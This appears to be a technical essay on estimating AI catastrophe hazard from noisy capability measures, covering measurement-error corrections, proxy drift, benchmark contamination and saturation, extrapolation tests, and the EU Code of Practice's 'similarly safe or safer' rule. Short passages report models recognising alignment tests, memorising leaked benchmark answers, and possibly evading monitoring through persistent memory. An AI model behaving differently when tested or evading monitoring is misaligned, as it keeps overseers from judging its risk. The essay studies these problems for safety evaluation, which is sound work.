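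### Prentice's formula for hazard models

The hazard at time t applies only to systems that have had no event yet, and these are not a random sample. Among systems with the same reading, the truly more capable ones tend to have events sooner, so those that remain become less capable on average. Prentice worked out the consequence in 1982, seven years before his paper on surrogate endpoints. Truong notes that he supported the approach with a study relating thyroid cancer to gamma radiation. Without other covariates, his formula, which *Raking and Regression Calibration* (2019) gives, is

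h(t | W) = h0(t) · E[exp(bX) | W, no event before t]

The condition "no event before t" makes the formula hard to use, because the average on the right depends on everything that has happened up to t. Suppose half the systems with a certain reading have a hazard of 0.1 a month and half have 0.3, so the average hazard starts at 0.2. After six months, 55 percent of the safer half have had no event, compared with 17 percent of the others. The average hazard of the remaining systems is then 0.146, so the hazard seems to fall although no system has become safer.

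If both hazards are a hundred times smaller, nearly all systems are still there after six months, and the average falls only from 0.002 to 0.00199. Analysts can therefore drop the condition when events are rare, as *Estimation in the Cox Survival Regression Model with Covariate Measurement Error* (2018) explains. The formula then reduces to the average hazard derived above.

Recorded catastrophes have so far been rare enough for the shortcut to work, but some scenarios assume they won't stay rare. In Gan's scenario, the hazard reaches 1.20 a month at the top of the index, where the shortcut would fail. Lesser incidents are more frequent, but a system usually stays in use after one, so the analyst can count every incident instead of dropping the system after the first.

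All of this assumes that the log of the hazard rises in a straight line with capability. If the hazard instead jumps at some threshold, measurement error blurs the jump, and a model fitted to the readings would show a gradual climb that begins well below the threshold. Suppose the hazard is 0.001 a month below the threshold and 0.1 above it. A system whose expected capability is 5 points below the threshold, with a remaining uncertainty of 5 points, has a 16 percent chance of being above it. Its expected hazard is therefore 0.017 a month, or 17 times the lower value.

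Simple corrections may not be enough in such cases. *Cox Model with Covariate Measurement Error and Unknown Changepoint* (2018) compares several corrections in simulations of a Cox model, the standard hazard model in medicine. In these simulations, the covariate's effect changes at a certain level. When events were rare, Prentice's method with an added bias correction stayed much closer to the target than the uncorrected fit or regression calibration did at their worst. *Estimation in the Cox Survival Regression Model* reports that Prentice's original method had significant bias even when events were rare.

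### Correcting the slope

Regression calibration replaces each reading with a prediction of the true value and then fits the hazard model to the predictions. *Raking and Regression Calibration* credits Prentice with introducing it for hazard models. In the example, a reading of 40 becomes 32, a reading of 10 becomes 8, and the fitted slope rises from 0.08 to 0.1. An analyst can also fit the model to the raw readings and then correct the result, as *An Approximate Quasi-Likelihood Approach for Error-Prone Failure Time Outcomes and Exposures* (2020) does. With one covariate, the correction divides both the slope and its standard error by r, so the estimate becomes less biased but more uncertain.

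*Including an infrequently measured time-dependent error-prone covariate in survival analyses* (2025) points out that the method works because the prediction has Berkson error, meaning that the true values scatter around the predicted one. This kind of error does not bias the estimated slope.

To make the predictions, the analyst needs to know the size of the error, which can be estimated from repeated measurements if the error is random. Suppose testers run each model twice and the difference between the two scores has a variance of 50. Each score contributes half of that, so the error variance is 25. If the scores have a total variance of 125, the remaining 100 is real variation, and r is 100/125, or 0.8. Averaging four runs per model would reduce the error variance to about 6 and raise r to 0.94.

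Correcting systematic error requires comparison with a better measure. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* describes how nutrition researchers ask some participants to keep a more careful record of what they eat, then use it to correct everyone's questionnaire answers, though that record may also be imperfect. For AI, the equivalent would be an expensive trial of a few models on real work, which analysts could use to correct the other models' scores on cheaper tests. According to the review, the two measures must be linearly related, with equal scatter throughout. The ARC-AGI-3 results would be hard to correct in this way, because the adapted setup adds 48 percentage points for Gemini 4 Argon and 17 for Fable 5.2.

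Measurement usually ends when the event occurs, which can also bias the predictions, as *Including an infrequently measured time-dependent error-prone covariate in survival analyses* warns. The same bias could arise if developers withdrew AI models after serious incidents, because the most dangerous models would then have the fewest readings.

In simulation-extrapolation, which Cook and Stefanski introduced in 1994, the analyst adds artificial noise of known size to the readings, refits the model and sees how far the slope falls. In the example, the slope is 0.080 with the original error variance of 25, 0.067 when added noise raises that variance to 50, and 0.057 at 75. The analyst then fits a curve to these points and extends it back to a variance of zero. A straight line through the first two points gives 0.093, and a quadratic curve through all three gives 0.097, close to the true slope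 of 0.1. The method requires no assumption about how true capability is distributed, but the estimate depends on which curve the analyst chooses.

Without repeated measurements or a better measure, analysts can still use either method by assuming an error variance, based on the literature or expert knowledge. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error* deals with this use of the two methods. In the example, with the variance of the readings at 125 and the fitted slope at 0.08, the result is very sensitive to the assumption:

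| Assumed standard deviation of error | r | Corrected slope | Hazard at 40 points above average, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.93 | 0.086 | 31 |
| 5 points | 0.80 | 0.100 | 55 |
| 7 points | 0.61 | 0.132 | 193 |

Few developers or evaluators publish enough repeated runs to distinguish a measurement error of 3 points from one of 7, but assuming one value rather than the other changes the estimated hazard of a much stronger system by a factor of six.

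A joint Bayesian model estimates the true capabilities, the size of the error and the slope of the hazard together. The analyst specifies how capability varies between systems, how the readings and the hazard depend on it, and a starting range for every unknown quantity. A computer then finds the combinations of values that fit the readings and the incidents. *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (2016) compares this approach with regression calibration for linear, logistic and Cox models. The joint model's advantage for AI is that its final range for the slope includes the uncertainty about r. It can also combine different measures, such as an index and a time horizon, when some systems have only one of them.

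Like the others, this approach needs repeated measurements or good prior knowledge. It also needs a realistic description of how capability varies, and a single normal distribution describes successive generations of AI models poorly. Incidents also influence the capability estimates, so if a model has many incidents because it tends to ignore instructions, the fit may wrongly estimate its capability as higher than its scores indicate.

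Epoch AI's Bayesian fit already makes part of this correction, because an ECI averaged over plausible values resembles the prediction used in regression calibration. If the prior matches the real spread of models, the remaining error is mainly Berkson error, and dividing the slope by r again would overcorrect. But the fit accounts only for noise in the benchmark scores, so it doesn't correct for a setup that lowers the scores of every model from one developer.

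### Error in a record without catastrophes

With no catastrophes to fit, an analyst cannot estimate a catastrophe slope directly. A slope estimated from lesser incidents is subject to attenuation from measurement error, which carries over if the analyst uses that slope in the catastrophe model. A slope set by judgement, such as Gan's 2.197, avoids this attenuation because it was not estimated from noisy data. It describes the effect of true capability, so the analyst should leave it unchanged and apply it to each system's expected capability instead of the raw reading.

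Measurement error can also lead the analyst to assign exposure to the wrong level of capability. The highest scores are partly due to luck, so those systems' months of safe operation are evidence about somewhat weaker systems than the scores suggest. For example, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that the model's months of use could count as exposure at a time horizon of 5 hours or 66 hours.

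Suppose systems with a reading 20 points above the mean have run for 300 system-months without a catastrophe. The 3/T rule limits each system's hazard to 0.01 a month. A developer now plans a new-generation system whose true capability is 40 points above the old mean. An analyst who ignores measurement error sees a gap of 20 points, applies the slope of 0.08 estimated from lesser incidents and gets a limit of about 0.05 a month. But the old systems' true capability averaged only 16 points above the mean, so the gap is 24 points, and the true slope is 0.1. After allowing for the constant term, the limit is about 0.10 a month, twice as high. About half of the difference comes from the slope and half from assigning the old systems' exposure to too high a capability, so an analyst who corrects only the slope still gets a limit that is too low.

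## Whether a reading keeps its meaning over time

Even with all random error removed, the same reading may stand for one level of capability in 2024 and another in 2026. The general relation is

X = g(W, t)

where X is hazard-relevant capability, W is the reading averaged over enough runs to remove random error, and t is the system's date. A reading keeps its meaning if g is the same at every date. Proxy drift is a change in g over time. In the simplest case, X = W + δt, so capability at a fixed reading rises by δ points a year, or falls if δ is negative.

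Pretraining loss shows how large drift can be. Ivanov found that among open reasoning models with the same loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. If the ECI measures capability correctly and hazard doubles every 10 ECI points, a model is 2.6 times as hazardous as one released two years earlier with the same loss.

### Why more data doesn't help

Suppose an analyst estimates the incident rate at a given loss from older systems and applies it to a system built two years later. The estimate's standard error is about 10 percent with 100 incidents and about 1 percent with 10,000, but the new system's true rate is 2.6 times the estimate in both cases. The larger sample makes the analyst more confident in the wrong figure, and adding data from even older systems increases the drift.

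Averaging repeated runs reduces random error but not drift. Random error flattens the fitted slope, but drift can flatten or steepen it. Suppose the true slope b is 0.1 and all the systems are at the frontier, where readings rise by 14 points a year. If the drift δ is 3 points a year, capability rises by 17 points a year and the fitted slope is 0.121. If δ is −3, the fitted slope is 0.079. Either slope forecasts well while readings and capability keep rising at these rates, but not after one of the rates changes.

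### What causes drift

The same training compute or pretraining loss comes to indicate more capability over time, mainly because better training methods raise capability without changing the reading. The same benchmark score on a finished model often comes to indicate less, because training on tasks that resemble the benchmark raises the score more than it raises the underlying ability, and leaked answers raise only the score.

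Reinforcement learning is easiest on tasks where a program can check the answer, so recent gains are uneven across tasks. Suppose an index of these checkable tasks rises by 14 points in a year while models' judgement improves by the equivalent of 7. A hazard that depends on judgement would then grow by a factor of 1.6, but an estimate based on the index would be 2.6.

The testers' methods also change. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in how it fitted time horizons. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent but affected earlier models' horizons less. An analyst who combined figures published before and after the correction would have seen a false slowdown in progress.

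Tests of tendency can also drift if models get better at recognising them. Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, according to one of METR's *Notes* from November 2026. A clean result on an alignment test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for a recent model than for an older one.

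### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and writes a fix that must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark to remove faulty ones. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

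The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Most often, a correct fix failed because the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In other cases, the tests covered features that the description left out.

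These faults lower scores, but leaked solutions raise them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce official fixes or exact details of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which software version had introduced it.

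Together, these issues make a score ambiguous. Suppose the 82 faulty problems are impossible without prior knowledge and the other 418 are sound. A model with no such knowledge that passes 404 problems has solved 97 percent of the sound ones. A second model with the same score, but with 31 passes from leaked answers to faulty problems, has solved 89 percent of the sound ones. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the difference is about 12 index points, so the hazard would differ by a factor of more than two.

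A pass may not mean the work is good enough to use, either. Another of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing fixes that recent AI agents wrote. If that share stayed constant over time, it would only shift every reading, but nobody has shown that it does.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and says that Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on the problems, in February 2026. Two models of equal ability may therefore score differently if one was tested before the upgrade and the other after.

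OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Over eight months, the pass rate of frontier models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. A pass rate of 80.3 percent means 587 passes, but even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 passes were on broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

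An index can replace a benchmark that is no longer useful with a new one, but it has to link the two through models with scores on both. If leaked test data has inflated those models' scores on the old benchmark, the new one will look harder than it is, and models that do well on it will get index scores that are too high.

### When trends break on one measure but not another

A sudden change in the pace of progress is a useful test for drift. If two measures depend smoothly on the same capability and neither drifts, one is a smooth function of the other, so a sudden change of pace in one must appear in the other at the same time and in the same proportion. For example, if pretraining loss begins to fall seven times as fast, the ECI should begin to rise seven times as fast, whatever the shape of the curve relating them.

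The meaning of a capability reading for OpenAI's models has changed twice. In 2024, the ECI began rising faster while OpenAI's loss barely changed. In early 2026, the loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but Techkoll reports that METR saw no corresponding break in either the ECI or its own index, MCI.

The 2024 break is easier to explain, because loss does not capture reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Epoch AI examined the break in April 2026 by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later models' results. The ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale and an index of mathematics benchmarks had all accelerated. These three were best fitted by one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

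The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

The ECI trend also differs between developers. The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both accelerations and reached Anthropic later. Others attribute Anthropic's break to AI agents that speed up its research.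 The ECI trend alone can't show which explanation is right, but the two lead to different forecasts, since a new training method might raise the pace only once, while AI-assisted research could keep raising it.

The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss may come from the company catching up on pretraining. As evidence, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Catching up would explain the sudden fall in loss, but not why the ECI and MCI show no break.

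Three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, proposed a possible explanation for this mismatch on 5 December 2026. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how well they use additional output, the text a model writes while working on a task. A model that uses a long answer better can score higher on benchmarks even if its loss hardly changes. The ECI and MCI allow answers of different lengths, so they reflect improvements in both loss and the use of output. The explanation appeared in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports and that doesn't necessarily represent the whole organisation's view.

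The explanation requires one kind of progress to slow as the other speeds up. Suppose better prediction had contributed 1 of the 14 ECI points gained each year before 2026, and better use of output the other 13. A sevenfold acceleration in prediction would raise its contribution to 7 points, so output's contribution would have to fall from 13 to 7 to keep the total unchanged. A company that moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining might see such a shift, but the two changes would cancel out exactly only by coincidence. A partial offset is more plausible, because the indices are noisy enough to hide a modest acceleration over nine months. Evaluators could test the idea by limiting every model to the same amount of output. If METR's researchers are right, scores under the limit should show a clearer break in 2026.

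If two capability measures diverge over time, then at least one has drifted or they measure different abilities, but the divergence doesn't show which one to trust. Agreement between measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share the same fault.

### Lewis's argument about scales

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon may come from how researchers built the two measures. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks, so adding them may have tilted the ECI towards what the new models did best. METR's time-horizon suite joins very short tasks to longer ones, and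 progress appears to speed up at about the point where the short ones run out.

Lewis calls the evidence for this "far from conclusive". WeirdML is a single benchmark with a low slope, so the lack of acceleration on it fits his account, but it fits Epoch's explanation equally well. The tilt might even be an improvement, because if dangerous plans depend more on multi-step reasoning as models get stronger, an index that gives such reasoning more weight may track the hazard better.

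He claims more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether a rise in the ECI from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as one from 150 to 160. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores would show only the order of the models. Educational testers have the same problem when they combine tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, children's learning seems to speed up or slow down as they go through school, and there is little evidence to decide between the methods.

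Lewis also argues that the ECI and the time horizon largely show the same trend on different scales. The ECI rises in a fairly straight line and the horizon rises exponentially, but the logarithm of the horizon tracks both the ECI and the plain share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each additional 6 percent of tasks completed corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. He thinks the horizon rises exponentially because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

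Treating hours of horizon as equal units of capability gives a strange result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the step between them would be larger than all earlier progress in AI put together.

### What unequal intervals do to a hazard model

Within the observed range, the choice of scale does not matter if the hazard curve can take any shape. If an analyst replaces W with any increasing function of it, m(W), such a curve can be refitted to give every system the same estimated hazard as before. The log-linear formula has a fixed shape, so its estimates can change with the scale. With only a handful of model generations, an analyst may not be able to fit anything more flexible.

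Beyond the observed range, the scale determines the answer. Suppose the hazard was 0.001 a month for Opus 4.5 and 0.002 for Opus 4.6. One analyst fits the log-linear formula to the horizon in minutes and another fits it to the logarithm of the horizon. Both match the two known systems exactly, but they part ways for a system with a horizon of a 40-hour working week:

| Horizon | Hazard, using minutes | Hazard, using the logarithm |
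|---|---|---|
| 293 minutes | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 500 minutes | 0.0014 | 0.0015 |
| 719 minutes | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 2,400 minutes | 0.031 | 0.005 |

The estimates differ by about 8 percent within the range of known systems and by a factor of six beyond it. Similarly, a ten-point increase on an index multiplies the hazard by a known amount only if the relation found among older systems continues to hold on that scale.

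Expert judgement also depends on the scale. Gan assumed that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability index. If Gan had used the square of the index, the upper half would begin at 0.71 on the original scale, and only 53 percent of the danger in the same scenario would lie above that point. An expert who answered "three quarters" for both scales would be describing two different hazard curves.

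The best reply to Lewis is that a hazard model needs only a capability scale on which the hazard follows a simple rule, whether or not a true scale exists. Analysts can look for such a scale by testing predictions. Nguyen and Fithian did this for time horizons, comparing several ways of converting human time into difficulty by how well each predicted results withheld from the fit. A flexible curve shared by all the AI models predicted better than METR's straight line, although METR's earlier attempts with a separate curve for each model had not. Lewis himself suggests that money may be the least bad measure of AI capability, which also means choosing a scale for its link to an outcome.

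For a hazard model, the outcome would be minor incidents. An analyst could find the scale on which the logarithm of the incident rate rose linearly with the capability score across six generations of models, then use it to predict the rates for the seventh and eighth. If both predictions were right, a ten-point increase would have a practical meaning, because it would correspond to a fixed percentage rise in the incident rate. But two correct predictions are limited evidence, and a scale that predicts minor incidents may not predict catastrophes.

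### Checks from educational testing

Schools that change their tests every year often repeat some earlier questions, which testers call anchor items. Since these questions have not changed, any difference in the results on them should come from the pupils.

Suppose evaluators keep 50 secret tasks as anchors, and the log-odds of success on them rise by 0.1 per index point. A 2024 model passes 30 percent of the tasks and a 2026 model passes 70 percent. Their log-odds differ by 1.7, which puts the models 17 points apart. If the main index puts them 25 points apart, the other 8 points may come from drift, in which case the index would overstate the growth in hazard by a factor of 1.7.

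The two reference models that fix the ECI scale can't show whether a benchmark has become easier for newer models because of leaks or targeted training.

Anchor tasks for AI would have to stay secret, which is difficult because testing a model on its developer's servers sends the tasks to the developer. Old models and the tools that testers used with them at the time would have to remain available. The tasks would have to be neither too easy for the new model nor too hard for the old one. Models several generations apart have few such tasks in common, so evaluators would have to link each generation to the next. If each link had an independent error of 3 points, the total error after four links would be 6 points.

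Another check is for measurement invariance, which means that a question works the same way for different groups. Testers compare people from two groups who have the same overall ability. If one group still does better on a question, the question measures something besides that ability. For AI, the groups could be older and newer models, or models from different developers. Newer models would solve a leaked question more often than older models with the same overall score.

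There are too few AI models for this to work well on single items. An analyst needs about 40 models in each group to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 50 and 80 percent. Running one model many times doesn't make up for having too few models, because a model usually passes an item every time or fails it every time. Lewis notes that the ECI covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, whereas a human ability test may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people.

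Evaluators can still look for leaks by comparing groups of items. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and leaks should raise scores on those tasks more than on the private ones. When METR recalculated its horizons without the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the fall came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar tasks elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the result shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate. The comparison showed that Opus 4.6's horizon depended unusually heavily on the public tasks, but not whether the cause was a leak or a real strength.

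Comparisons between items also can't detect drift that affects all of them equally. If targeted training raised newer models' scores by 5 points on every item, their overall scores would rise by 5 points too, and no item would stand out. To find such drift, an analyst needs evidence from outside the test, such as people's grades of the models' ordinary work or the rate of lesser incidents.

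## When a new system only appears to lie inside the observed range

A false in-range reading occurs when a new system's proxy value falls within the range of earlier systems' values but its hazard-relevant capability falls outside the range of theirs. Analysts usually check only the proxy value when deciding whether an old safety record applies to a new system. A false in-range reading can therefore make the earlier systems' months without a catastrophe seem to limit the new system's hazard, even though that record is evidence about systems whose capability was different.

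The check would be reliable if every reading W were a function of capability X, W = f(X), with f strictly increasing and the same for old and new systems. A new system whose reading fell between those of two old systems would then have a capability between theirs. In practice, the proxy may leave out part of X, f may stop rising near the top of the scale, or f may change over time. Repeating the tests reduces random error but doesn't fix any of these problems.

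### Three ways to get a false reading

A proxy can miss a dimension of capability that has changed. Pretraining loss puts o3 next to GPT-4o, although they are 18 points apart on the ECI, and training compute probably puts GPT-5 below the weaker GPT-4.5. A general index has the same weakness when a hazard depends on one skill. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Claude Fable 5 was only 2 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI but solved 80.3 percent of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, against 58.6 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that difference in scores corresponds to about 11 ECI points, though some of it may come from broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

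A model can also reach a test's ceiling. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, and describes both as the most these tests can measure. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, a model with a capability of 180 should score 98.2 percent and one at 202 should score 99.8 percent. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, the weaker model fails about two and the stronger one usually fails none.

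A perfect score gives only a lower limit on capability. By the 3/n rule, a model that passes all 100 tasks could still have a failure rate of up to 3 percent, which puts that limit 35 points above the benchmark's difficulty.

With drift, the same reading corresponds to more capability over time. Ivanov found that open reasoning models gained 6.9 ECI points a year at a fixed loss. At that rate, a gap of 22 points would open in a little over three years.

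### What the old record is worth

Suppose several earlier systems, all with the same true capability, have run for 1,000 system-months in total without a catastrophe. The 3/T rule gives an upper limit of 0.003 a month on the hazard of each. A new system has the same proxy reading but is 22 points more capable. If hazard doubles every 5 points, the new system's hazard is 2^(22/5), or about 21, times as high, so its upper limit is 0.063 a month. Over a year, the upper limit on the risk is 53 percent, but an analyst who relied on the proxy would quote 3.5 percent.

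The doubling rate is an assumption that we can't test against the old record, because all the old systems had the same level of capability. The table shows the effect of other rates.

| Hazard doubles every | Multiple for 22 points | Upper limit per month | Upper limit on one-year risk | Value of the old record, in months of the new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no effect of capability) | 1 | 0.003 | 3.5% | 1,000 |
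| 20 points | 2.1 | 0.006 | 7% | 466 |
| 10 points | 4.6 | 0.014 | 15% | 218 |
| 5 points | 21 | 0.063 | 53% | 47 |

These are upper limits, and the true hazard may be far lower. But even at the slowest of the three doubling rates, the quoted bound is too low by half.

The last column comes from the survival formula. If the new system's hazard is λ and the old systems' is λ/21, the chance that the old systems get through 1,000 months without a catastrophe is e^(−1000λ/21). The new system would have the same chance of getting through about 47 months, so the two records are equally strong evidence about λ. Fifty copies of the new system would provide more evidence than that in their first month, but if each copy's hazard were at the limit of 0.063, the chance of a catastrophe that month would be about 96 percent.

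### Readings that are new only in combination

A second measure doesn't help much if the analyst checks each measure separately. Suppose two measures have a correlation of 0.9 among earlier systems, about the same as the correlation between Ho and colleagues' index and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. A new system scores 0.5 standard deviations below average on the first measure and 1.5 above average on the second. Each score is ordinary on its own, but earlier systems at −0.5 on the first measure averaged −0.45 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The new system's second score is therefore about 4.5 standard deviations above the average for systems with the same first score.

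Statisticians call this hidden extrapolation. They can detect it with the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of the data and takes correlations into account. For two standardised measures z1 and z2 with correlation r, it is

D² = (z1² − 2r·z1·z2 + z2²) / (1 − r²)

Here D² is (0.25 + 1.35 + 2.25)/0.19, or about 20. If the measures follow a normal distribution, 95 percent of systems have a D² below about 6, and only about one in 25,000 has a value this large. If the two measures were uncorrelated, the same readings would give a D² of only 2.5.

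Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, fitted a model to data on diabetes patients and had software search for the values that maximised predicted disease progression. It chose high LDL cholesterol together with low total cholesterol, which no patient can have, because the total includes LDL. The problem is also common in ecology. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, examined a model that predicts where an Australian shrub can grow. Of 10,785 places where every climate variable was within the range of the original data, 6,617 (61 percent) had unfamiliar combinations of those variables.

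The limit of 6 assumes that the analyst knows the true averages and correlations. With n earlier systems and p measures, Ash and colleagues give the appropriate limit as (n + 1)(n − 1)p/(n(n − p)) times a value from the F distribution. For two measures, the 95 percent limit is 9.8 with twelve systems, 13.5 with eight and 30.6 with five. An analyst with five earlier systems would therefore not flag the new system in the example, even if its estimated D² were still 20.

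For general use, Ash and colleagues prefer a test that rarely flags a system when data are scarce, because a correlation in a small sample may be due to chance. A hazard analyst has reason to prefer a more sensitive test, since missing a dangerous system is much worse than examining a harmless one. Flagging the most unusual 20 percent of systems instead of 5 percent would lower the limit for known correlations from 6 to 3.2.

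### The convex hull test

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, developed another test for political scientists who ask "what if" questions of historical data. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. With one measure, it is the range from the minimum to the maximum. With two measures, it is the shape a rubber band would make if someone stretched it around the points. A new point x lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the old points,

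x = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. King and Zeng found a way to check this quickly even with many variables.

Their examples come from a dataset on countries' political and economic conditions. A hypothetical autocratic Poland in 1990 lies inside the hull because the data include autocracies that resembled Poland in other ways, but a hypothetical autocratic Canada in 1996 lies outside it. When they switched every full democracy to an autocracy and vice versa, only 28.4 percent of the 5,814 resulting cases fell inside the hull.

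King and Zeng also proved that if two models fit about equally well at the centre of the data, and their slopes never exceed L1 and L2, their predictions at a distance d from the centre can differ by at most about (L1 + L2)d, a limit that grows with distance. For example, if neither model's log hazard changes by more than 0.1 per index point, their hazards can differ by a factor of up to e², or 7.4, at 10 points from the centre. The proof assumes there are no sudden jumps, so the limit does not apply if hazard jumps at some threshold of capability.

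The hull can contain empty regions. If all earlier systems scored either 120 or 160 on an index, a new system at 140 is inside the hull, even though every earlier system is 20 points away. King and Zeng therefore also measure how much of the data lies near the new point. For each data point, they take its gap from the new point on each variable, divide it by that variable's range and average the results. The data point counts as near if this distance is below roughly the average distance between pairs of data points. By this rule, about a quarter of the data was near a fully democratic Hungary in 1989, and almost none was near a fully democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996. A hazard analyst should count nearby system-months instead of nearby systems, since a model that ran for a week provides little evidence.

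Outliers make the hull too large. One specialised model with an extreme hacking score and very little use could stretch the hull far enough to include a later, widely used model.

The distance and hull tests cannot detect a change in a dimension that nobody measured. They use only the recorded readings, so two systems with identical readings get identical results, even if they differ in other ways. The tests also fail if every measure has reached its ceiling or drifted in the same way. Passing them therefore shows only that the new system resembles earlier ones in the ways the analyst measured.

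### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a rule of this kind. Developers can choose to sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission lists 21 signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

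That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier "safe reference model" with regard to a particular risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
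2. The model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk, are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is materially higher.

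The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information about the reference model.

A model with this status doesn't need an independent external evaluation of the risk, and the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the status covers every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its safety report. Wrongly placing a model inside the observed range would therefore remove some of the outside checks most likely to reveal the error.

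The benchmark condition deals fairly well with omitted abilities because it covers both general and risk-specific tests, and a low score on one can't offset a high score on another. Under this condition, o3 could not have counted as similar to GPT-4o, although it would have if the two were compared on pretraining loss. But the condition covers only abilities, so a model with the same scores and a stronger tendency to misbehave would still meet it.

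The Code's condition is weakest when the reference model has reached a benchmark's maximum score. If the reference model scored 100 percent, every later model meets the condition on that test. The benchmarks must be "state-of-the-art", and a regulator could argue that a saturated test is not, but the Code doesn't explicitly require room for a higher score.

The condition avoids the best-documented form of drift because it doesn't use compute or loss, but it doesn't explicitly require the developer to test both models in the same way at the same time. If a year of better tools has raised the reference model's recorded score, a stronger new model might appear no better in its first tests. The safety margin and the Code's general requirement for thorough elicitation reduce this risk.

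The condition about new ways of causing harm can catch a dimension that no benchmark measures, as long as somebody thinks of it. For example, a developer might foresee that a model with persistent memory could evade monitoring in a new way. But a more capable model may only be better at a familiar kind of attack. That would change the probability of a known scenario without adding a new one, so the condition could also miss a capability gain that a saturated or drifting test had hidden.

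The condition about known differences is the broadest, since it includes tendencies and safeguards. It can also work despite a ceiling or drift if the developer has other evidence that the new model is stronger. But a developer that hasn't noticed a difference still meets the condition, because it covers only known differences. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which makes developers less likely to miss one.

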